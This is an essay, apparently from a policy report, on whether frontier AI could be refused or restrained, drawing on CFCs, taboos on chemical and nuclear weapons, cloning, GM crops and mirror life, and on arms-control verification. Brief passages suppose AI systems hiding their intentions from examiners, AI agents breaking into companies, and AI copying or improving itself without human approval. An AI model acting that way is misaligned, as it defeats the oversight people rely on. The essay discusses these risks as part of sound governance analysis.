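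Part of the disagreement is about what "available" means. Chemists had known of these molecules since the 1930s, and by the early 1980s DuPont knew which ones looked promising. But nobody yet knew whether they were safe to breathe over long periods, how to make them cheaply in bulk, or how to redesign millions of machines to use them. Substitutes for use in spray cans were ready before the ban, while those for refrigerators had been identified but not fully developed. Companies did most of the remaining work once they expected a binding rule.

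Dugoua reconciles this with Barrett's theory by adding learning to it. In the model, the cost of the next cut depends on how much countries have already cut:

*c*ₜ = *c*ₜ₋₁ × (1 − *r*)^*q*ₜ₋₁

Here *c* is the cost of removing one more unit of pollution, *q* is the amount removed in a period, and *r* is the rate of learning. If *r* is 1% and countries remove 50 units, a cost of $100 per unit falls to just over $60 in the next period. Countries can start with a modest agreement they expect to afford, and meeting it makes a stricter one affordable. Montreal, London and Copenhagen fit this pattern well. The first agreement still has to be binding, because companies will not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a product that nobody has to buy.

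### Substitutes for frontier AI

Frontier AI has several partial substitutes, but none yet does most of what people expect from stronger models. The easiest is to keep using existing models and stop training new ones. This would keep the help that models now give with programming, writing and research, but could lose many of the medical advances that Amodei hopes for. Engineers could still improve the results from the same models by giving them better tools or more time on each task.

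The dangers of existing models would also remain. The agents that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 would still be in use, and so would the open-weight models that can write attacks on software. This option makes most sense for someone who worries mainly about what the next models might do.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt but list the delay to AI's benefits among its drawbacks. They think decades of research could be needed before the halt ended. Today's models might be a good substitute for more advanced ones for two years, but not for thirty.

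A society that allowed only narrow AI systems could keep a good part of the expected progress in biology and engineering. Narrow systems are models built for one kind of task, such as designing a drug or a turbine blade. The best-known is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It has produced predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

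Narrow models would lack the flexibility of general ones, which can make the prediction and also read the literature, write the software and plan the next experiment. AlphaFold also depended on a public archive of well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and few other fields have data that good. Replacing one general model could therefore take hundreds of narrow ones, each with its own data and specialists, and some tasks would never have a model built for them.

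A narrow system can also be dangerous in its own field, much as HFCs spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) altered a model designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it would generate them instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

A third approach is to build general systems that answer questions but do not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), proposes one called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and a second part would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would not try to change the world, which should remove its reason to deceive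 people or resist being switched off.

Such a system could keep much of the scientific value of frontier AI, since it could suggest hypotheses and forecast experimental results. It could also estimate whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. But it would not do the work of an agent, such as writing and testing a program over several hours or running a company's accounts, and that work is a large part of what developers now sell. The restriction may also be easy to undo. A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having a simple program carry out each answer.

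Bengio's paper laid out a research plan for Scientist AI, not a product that could compete with commercial models. Scientist AI resembles the CFC substitutes of the early 1980s, which looked promising but needed years of work and had no market. A binding rule against more dangerous designs might draw investment to it, as the Montreal Protocol did for refrigerants. The comparison is a little generous, because chemists knew that the new refrigerants would cool things and were mainly unsure about safety and cost. It is much less certain that a non-agentic system can be made as capable as its rivals and stay non-agentic.

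No leading AI company seems to be in DuPont's position yet. DuPont could give up a low-profit product that made up 2% of its sales, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI and expect stronger models to bring in most of their future income. A company ahead in building safer systems might one day gain from a rule that its competitors could not easily meet, but only if those systems were worth more to it under the rule than its share of an unrestricted market.

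### Keeping an advantage over rivals

A substitute can do the same job as a technology but may not give its owner the same advantage over rivals. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, and its owner loses nothing if the neighbours keep their old refrigerators. Armies and AI companies, however, lose when a rival has a better system. A government can sometimes keep its advantage by other means, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones. But it is hard to name a weapon or product that would make up for a large disadvantage in AI.

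One answer is that rivals don't lose ground to each other if they all accept the substitute. Suppose two companies agree to use a safer design, and each earns $50 billion a year. If both build the riskier design instead, they split the same market but each spends $10 billion more, so each earns $40 billion. But if only one breaks the agreement, it earns $80 billion and the other earns $10 billion. So each is tempted to break the agreement and afraid that the other will.

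The United States did not face this problem with CFCs, since the EPA estimated that the benefits of acting alone would be many times the costs. DuPont did face it, because a company that switched to more expensive chemicals alone would have lost its customers. The treaty removed most of that risk by binding DuPont's competitors and restricting trade with countries outside it. Binding rivals to the same rules has therefore worked at least once for companies, though CFCs were far less important to them than AI is to its developers. This approach is more likely to work among AI companies under one government than between the United States and China, because neither country can order the other to comply.

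Even a substitute that everyone accepts tends to preserve the current ranking, which suits the leader better than a company or country that hoped to overtake it. Poorer countries complained that replacing CFCs would give a few large companies in rich countries control of the new chemicals. They joined the agreement to phase out CFCs after getting more time and a promise of money and technology. Countries behind in AI would probably ask for something comparable, such as access to the best systems that an AI agreement still allowed.

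## Whether the technology is felt to be morally forbidden

Some people refuse a technology without working out what it would be worth to them, because a taboo makes them ashamed to make or use it. A company that expects a product to earn $1 billion and cost $2 billion in penalties will not sell it, but will change its mind if the expected earnings rise above $2 billion. Managers who found the product shameful would not reconsider even then, and might never have done the calculation.

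A taboo can also restrain people who do not share it. A doctor with no objection to cloning a child would still have to get a laboratory, money and a hospital's cooperation from people who do object. Their disgust gives the doctor a practical reason not to try. AI Impacts points out that a chief executive would put their reputation at serious risk just by suggesting that their company build nuclear plants without following the safety rules.

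Colleagues usually enforce a taboo first, by shaming and excluding whoever breaks it. Funders may then refuse money for the work, and legislators may turn the norm into law, so that courts can punish people who feel no shame.

### Poison gas

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, before anyone had developed a gas shell, governments agreed not to fire shells that spread asphyxiating gas. According to the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it mattered much. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war.

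The ban returned after the war partly by accident. American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so their lobbyists exaggerated how terrible future gas attacks would be, which frightened people into wanting a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Both times, diplomats could say they were only confirming an existing rule, and Price and Tannenwald think the diplomats would probably not have agreed without the 1899 declaration.

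Several countries have broken the rule since. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Italy and Iraq did not repeat Germany's argument that gas was as humane as other weapons. Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule. Italy's excuse was that Ethiopia was not a "civilized nation". The 1899 declaration had made a similar distinction by applying only to wars between its signatories.

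In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Price noted in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that the attack provoked an international response that more than 100,000 earlier casualties in Syria had not. Both sides in the civil war denied using gas, and Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that these denials reinforced the norm against chemical weapons. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that prohibits making, keeping or using the weapons.

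The denials did little to protect Syrians. Inspectors verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. They restored them in July 2026, after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

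### Whether gas was any use

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020) that the moral explanation is mostly wrong, and that strong armies gave up poison gas because it does not work for them. A mask and suit that protect a soldier from gas cost less than $500, which is less than the soldier's rifle, but nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. In 1995, five members of a cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. An army would need tons of it to have much effect on a battlefield.

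Gas also slows an army that is trying to advance quickly, because its troops have to cross the contaminated ground. On this account, gas is mainly useful to weaker armies that fight each other from fixed positions, and to rulers who want to terrorise civilians. Iraq and Syria fit this pattern well.

Price and Tannenwald reply that military planners have often judged gas useful. In the Second World War, the United States did not use it against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective and where Price and Tannenwald see no threat of retaliation. Armies were also badly prepared for gas warfare, partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a normal weapon. The taboo therefore partly caused gas's low usefulness.

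They respond similarly to people who credit deterrence, the fear that an enemy would retaliate with gas. Both sides bombed cities with incendiaries despite the risk of retaliation, so there must be a reason they feared gas more.

The war in Ukraine is a recent test of the taboo on chemical weapons. Much of the front line has been static, which makes gas more useful, and Ukraine has no chemical arsenal to retaliate with. In March 2026 the German diplomat Nikolaus J. Korczynski said Russian forces had used riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in more than 12,500 cases (*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, 2026). Dutch and German intelligence agencies had also found that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent. Russia denies breaking the treaty. The taboo may have discouraged Russia from using deadlier nerve agents, but it did not prevent thousands of smaller violations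 once gas was useful and retaliation unlikely.

### Nuclear weapons

A lack of usefulness is less likely to explain restraint with nuclear weapons, since nobody doubts that they work. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which caused less destruction than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months earlier. In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would come to accept their use (Tannenwald 2005, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*).

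The United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation during the first ten years after World War II, yet it did not use the bomb in Korea or during the crises over Berlin and Dien Bien Phu. Officials had several reasons, including a shortage of bombs and doubts about their effect on the battlefield. Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons was also forming. It came largely from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, while the US government resisted any ban on use.

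Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, which is different from the fact that nobody has done it since 1945. It is a "bright line" because it covers even a small bomb on an empty battlefield. Under a rule against only "excessive" nuclear attacks, generals could have disagreed about which attacks were allowed.

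The public may not feel the nuclear taboo very strongly. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used a survey experiment to test when Americans would approve of a nuclear strike. They found only a weak aversion, and people's answers depended largely on how useful the strike would be. Answering a survey is much easier than ordering an attack, and officials may feel the taboo more strongly than voters. But the result suggests that the taboo could give way in a desperate war. In IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, researchers say their field no longer treats norms as simply holding or failing, and now studies how disputes change them.

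### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold off. Few people had reason to object to these limits, since infertile couples already had other ways to have children and hardly any scientist's career depended on cloning humans. In 2002, a company linked to a religious movement announced a cloned baby, but it never produced evidence.

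Safety was another strong reason to refuse human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar success rate in humans would mean many miscarriages and probably some severely ill children. Safe cloning would be a better test of the taboo.

The moral taboo against in vitro fertilisation (IVF) did not last. Religious leaders and some scientists condemned the idea of starting a human life in a dish, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work. In 1978 Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy. Many couples wanted the same treatment, and IVF has since led to more than ten million births. Disgust at a new technology may fade once people see families made happy by it.

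Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg in a way that later generations can inherit. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers showed how to cut DNA at a chosen place with a tool called CRISPR. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that using it to create a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society.

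The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the children to a new risk for very little benefit. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work almost at once. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

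The punishment was quick by the standards of international norms, but the taboo had failed to prevent the act. He had told several American scientists about the plan, and none of them made it public. A taboo depends on people willing to report a colleague, and they may hesitate when they are unsure of the facts or think private advice will be enough.

Nobody else is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo since then, but the taboo may be weakening. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease. It promised not to proceed until the method was safe, treating editing as a medical risk to manage rather than as something shameful in itself.

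### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A technology can acquire a stigma even if nobody has shown that it does harm. European governments approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between late 1998 and 2004, although nobody had shown that the existing ones had made anyone ill.

Timing had a lot to do with Britain's rejection of GM food. American GM soya began to arrive in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had spent years insisting the beef was safe, so many people did not believe them about GM food either. Campaigners called it "Frankenstein food", and by 1999 several large supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

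Shoppers lost very little by refusing genetically modified (GM) food, because the new crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and ordinary soya and maize were close substitutes. Europeans were much less strict where the benefit was obvious. People with diabetes kept using insulin made by GM bacteria, and farmers kept importing GM soya to feed their animals. The stigma therefore applied to growing and eating GM food, and barely to genetic modification itself.

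In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the European delays, but seed companies had already lost much of their interest. The European Union still grows about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. In December 2025, about 27 years after the approvals stopped, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for plants altered with newer gene-editing methods.

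### Mirror life

Mirror life is a rare case in which scientists have tried to create a norm against a technology long before anyone could build it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it.

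In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about this in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*. Some had previously worked towards mirror cells. The group thought that building one was at least ten years away, and urged that nobody build or fund one unless compelling evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make good drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

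Their argument is still a calculation about risk, and it may or may not become a taboo. Scientists also disagree about which research should be off limits. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs cheaply but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. It is too early to count this refusal as a success, because nobody has yet had to give up a mirror organism that was ready to build.

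### What the strong taboos share

Most of these norms forbid an act that people can describe in a few words, and most formed before many people had built careers on it.

| Technology | Forbidden act | When the norm appeared | Who had a stake in the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Using it in war | 1899, before a gas shell existed | Almost nobody until 1915 |
| Nuclear weapons | Using one first | Over the years after 1945 | Large armed forces and laboratories |
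| Human cloning | Creating a cloned child | 1997, within weeks of Dolly's announcement | Almost nobody |
| Heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | By 2015, soon after CRISPR | Few scientists |
| GM crops in Europe | Growing or eating them | 1996–99, as they reached the shops | Seed companies and few European farmers |
| Mirror life | Building a living mirror cell | 2024, at least a decade ahead | Very few scientists |

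Nuclear weapons are the exception, since the taboo grew after two cities had been destroyed and while governments were spending heavily on more bombs. But the taboo forbids only using them. The people who design, guard and maintain the weapons can keep their jobs without breaking it, so they had less reason to fight it than to fight a ban on possession.

Being easy to name and meeting strong moral opposition before many people depend on it are not enough to stop a technology. IVF met both conditions but succeeded because it gave people something they badly wanted and could not easily get another way. The stronger taboos mostly cover acts with a small benefit or a good substitute, so it is hard to tell how much the taboo itself contributes to the refusal. He Jiankui's case is some of the best evidence that it contributes something, because his colleagues punished him for the act and not merely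 for a bad result.

A refusal can also last without a taboo. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, distinguishes moratoriums that ended quickly from those that became indefinite bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments, while the moratoriums on human cloning and heritable editing became lasting bans in many countries. That fits the idea that moral objections outlast safety concerns. But the 1958 pause in nuclear tests also led to a lasting ban on testing above ground, and the fear of radioactive fallout was a practical concern about health.

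### Frontier AI: widespread worry, little shame

There is no strong taboo against frontier AI. Many people worry about it, and some consider the most ambitious version immoral, but people rarely lose their reputations for building or using an AI model.

The clearest attempt to change this is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

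The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a papal adviser and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. This variety matters because a taboo held by only one political party is easy for the other to reject.

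Some signatories used the language of taboo. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, called creating superintelligent machines "immoral". But the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". The proposal would permit superintelligence once it was safe and popular, and these conditions closely resemble those set by the 2015 summit on genome editing. Someone who thought the act shameful in itself would not offer to permit it on those terms.

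Polls also show a public that wants caution more than a permanent refusal. All the polls below are of American adults in 2026.

| Poll | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | February | 63% think AI is advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | September | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival; 86% support independent safety standards |
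| CBS News | September | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |

The findings come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The organisers' own poll found that 64% of Americans did not want superintelligence developed until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence, but he seems to have got that number by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development. People who want some regulation do not necessarily oppose superintelligence, so the 64% figure is the better guide.

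Worry about AI is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives.

About a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People seldom feel ashamed of something they and their colleagues do daily, so a taboo on AI in general is very unlikely. A taboo on building much stronger systems could still develop, just as Europeans could use GM insulin and refuse GM food.

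The people who would have to enforce a taboo inside the field also have a lot to lose from one. AI Impacts notes that the norm against geoengineering worked by keeping the topic out of a small research community, and doubts that this would work for AI, where many people have already invested their careers. Some of them want a slower pace, as the 2026 petition by laboratory staff shows, but most of the signers still worked in the industry when they signed.

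### Naming the forbidden act

A taboo on superintelligence would need a clearer definition of superintelligence. The statement describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement of it requires only that they outperform all humans on most such tasks. A model could meet the second definition years before the first, and neither definition includes a test for whether a model meets it. A developer could also train a model without knowing how capable it would be, and so violate the taboo by accident.

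Training an AI model looks much like other computing work. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear power plant becomes recognisable early in its construction, while it may be hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. Vermeer considers agreement on norms important in all four of the technologies he studied, but people can agree on a norm only if they have roughly the same act in mind.

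A narrower act might be easier to forbid, such as letting an AI system improve itself or build a more capable successor without human direction. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, met in Beijing and proposed a red line against AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Most people can understand this rule, and it would not take away any chatbot they use now.

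A taboo on automating AI research would also come early enough to matter, though not as early in the technology's development as the norm against mirror life. OpenAI's models already help to supervise training, and the company has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A taboo would have to make the company embarrassed to admit to work it now advertises as an achievement.

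Human direction can disappear gradually. At first a researcher asks a model to write code. Later the model suggests experiments and the researcher picks one, and then the model runs hundreds and the researcher reads a summary. Eventually a manager may approve a whole training run without understanding its design. Each step differs only slightly from the one before, and no single event marks the change as clearly as the birth of a cloned child would. A company could also keep to the wording of the rule by having an employee click "approve" every morning.

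A rule could make the line clearer by requiring a named person to approve each large training run and be able to explain what it changes. A run without such a person would then be the forbidden act, and colleagues would know whom to blame. The presidents of the United States and China agreed on a narrow rule of this kind in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country gave up much by saying so, whereas a developer that forgoes automated research could give up a large lead over its rivals.

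### When a taboo is a mistake

Norms that people rarely reconsider can do a lot of harm if they are wrong. If the objections to IVF had prevailed, parents would have missed out on millions of children. AI Impacts, which values strong norms as a way to restrain dangerous technologies, also considers public support for the current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken".

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* applies this concern to AI. It estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. It warns that people who want to protect their jobs, or who dislike change, could take over a pause that others meant to be short. Germany's nuclear moratorium after Fukushima was supposed to last three months. If developers must first prove that a system is safe, the pause could last for decades, because an AI system might hide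 its intentions even under close examination.

Refusing frontier AI could mean giving up very large benefits. The essay mentions cures for disease and ageing, and economic models in which people become several orders of magnitude richer. It also argues that the case for catastrophe was mostly abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems. That argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken into real companies, though those break-ins were far from catastrophic.

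Supporters of a taboo can answer that society can correct an excessive refusal later, as it did with IVF, but may be unable to recover from a catastrophe. This is a good argument for a short delay but a weaker one for a long delay, because people who die waiting for a cure do not benefit when the taboo fades. A taboo on a single act, such as unsupervised self-improvement, would do less harm than one on all stronger models, provided that developers could get most of the medical benefits without that act.

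Even with the statement's two conditions for lifting it, a prohibition might last longer than it should. European scientists had largely concluded by 2010 that GM crops were no riskier in themselves than conventional ones, yet most European farmers still do not grow them. If AI researchers agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public might be just as slow to believe them.

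## Whether a breach can be detected

Governments and companies that want to maintain a refusal may still abandon it if they suspect a rival of cheating. Verification has to be quick as well as reliable, because a party that learns of a breach too late can do little about it.

Suppose observers have a 10% chance each month of noticing a forbidden project. If the project takes three years, as a battleship might, they have about a 98% chance of noticing it before it is finished (1 − 0.9³⁶). If it takes three months, the chance is about 27%.

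Speed also matters in a model by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. One state promises not to arm, and another state watches it. Leaving out the small discount on later payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right-hand side is what the state can expect to gain by cheating. *λ* is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period, *G* is the value of success, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, which it withdraws if it discovers the cheating. The other side always learns of a successful project, because the cheater reveals the new weapon to win concessions. It detects an unfinished project with probability *τ*.

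If *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2, a project with a 10% chance of success requires a detection rate of at least 33%. If the chance of success is 20%, the rate must be at least 88%, but 38% is enough if the weapon is worth only 60. Fast and decisive weapons therefore need very close monitoring. An agreement that lets a state keep 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a hidden extra bomb would make less difference.

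### What else inspectors learn

Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to monitor an agreement. When they aren't, a state can let inspectors in, and with enough access the inspectors could detect almost any breach. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that distrust alone cannot explain why arms control is so rare. But inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. If one side needs a 60% chance of detecting a breach, and the other feels safe only with inspections that give at most 50%, they cannot agree.

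Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for the common explanation that Saddam obstructed inspectors to make Iran believe Iraq was still armed.

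Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see the ships under construction. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. France wanted inspectors in Germany, but Britain feared that inspections of its own forces would reveal how small its stocks of war material had become.

A better method of inspection can sometimes detect a breach without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others.

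### Telling military from civilian uses

Inspectors also have to recognise a breach when they see one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because a visit to one site can reveal secrets about much else.

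| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: states agreed limits | Nuclear technology: states agreed limits and accepted inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, with few or restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

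Whether a breach can be detected can change as a technology develops. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American officials could tell them apart and stopped asking for inspections.

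Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology never became easy to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is fairly isolated from everything else, so inspectors can examine it without seeing much of a country's other secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concerns about what inspectors might learn about the rest of their armed forces.

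Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no working means of verification. The group contains only five technologies, and states had other reasons to avoid limiting some of them, so it suggests a serious obstacle to agreement but does not show that agreement is impossible.

### Nuclear tests

Nuclear tests are among the easiest breaches to detect from a distance. An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and one in the air or the ocean makes sound waves that travel long distances. Tests can also release radioactive particles that drift across borders.

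In early 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept and how much spying it would risk, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

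The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. Its organisation, the CTBTO, has 307 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories in operation. According to a CTBTO statement of 6 February 2026, they can detect a test equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

The organisation issued that statement because the United States had accused China of conducting a small test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. The CTBTO first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, which were far too weak for it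 to determine their cause with confidence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial, which relied on the first statement.

An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. That requires ratification by 44 specific countries, and nine of them have not ratified it. The organisation is still preparing for inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

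Countries have mostly stopped nuclear testing even though the test-ban treaty is not in force. India and Pakistan have observed a voluntary moratorium since 1998, and North Korea announced one in 2018 (VCDNP, 2026). The risk of detection is only one reason, but a government considering a large test knows that everyone would find out within hours.

### Biological weapons without inspections

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, just as 25 years of work had produced a usable arsenal. The official reason was that the weapons' effects were unpredictable and hard to control, since a disease could spread to the attacker's own troops or start an epidemic. The United States also had nuclear weapons for deterrence and, as Joy noted, little reason to develop weapons that others could easily copy. Nixon had political reasons too. Many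 people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 an army nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep.

Nixon banned American biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. In Coe and Vaynman's model, *G* was small, because a secret Soviet biological arsenal would not have cancelled out American nuclear weapons. The United States added toxins to the ban in February 1970 and destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, but continued defensive research, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

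Britain proposed the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

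Around the time Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the Soviet government decided to set up a large one using the new methods of genetic engineering (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet programme had five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* puts Biopreparat's staff at 50,000. Even a programme that size was hard to recognise from outside because, as Daley points out, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

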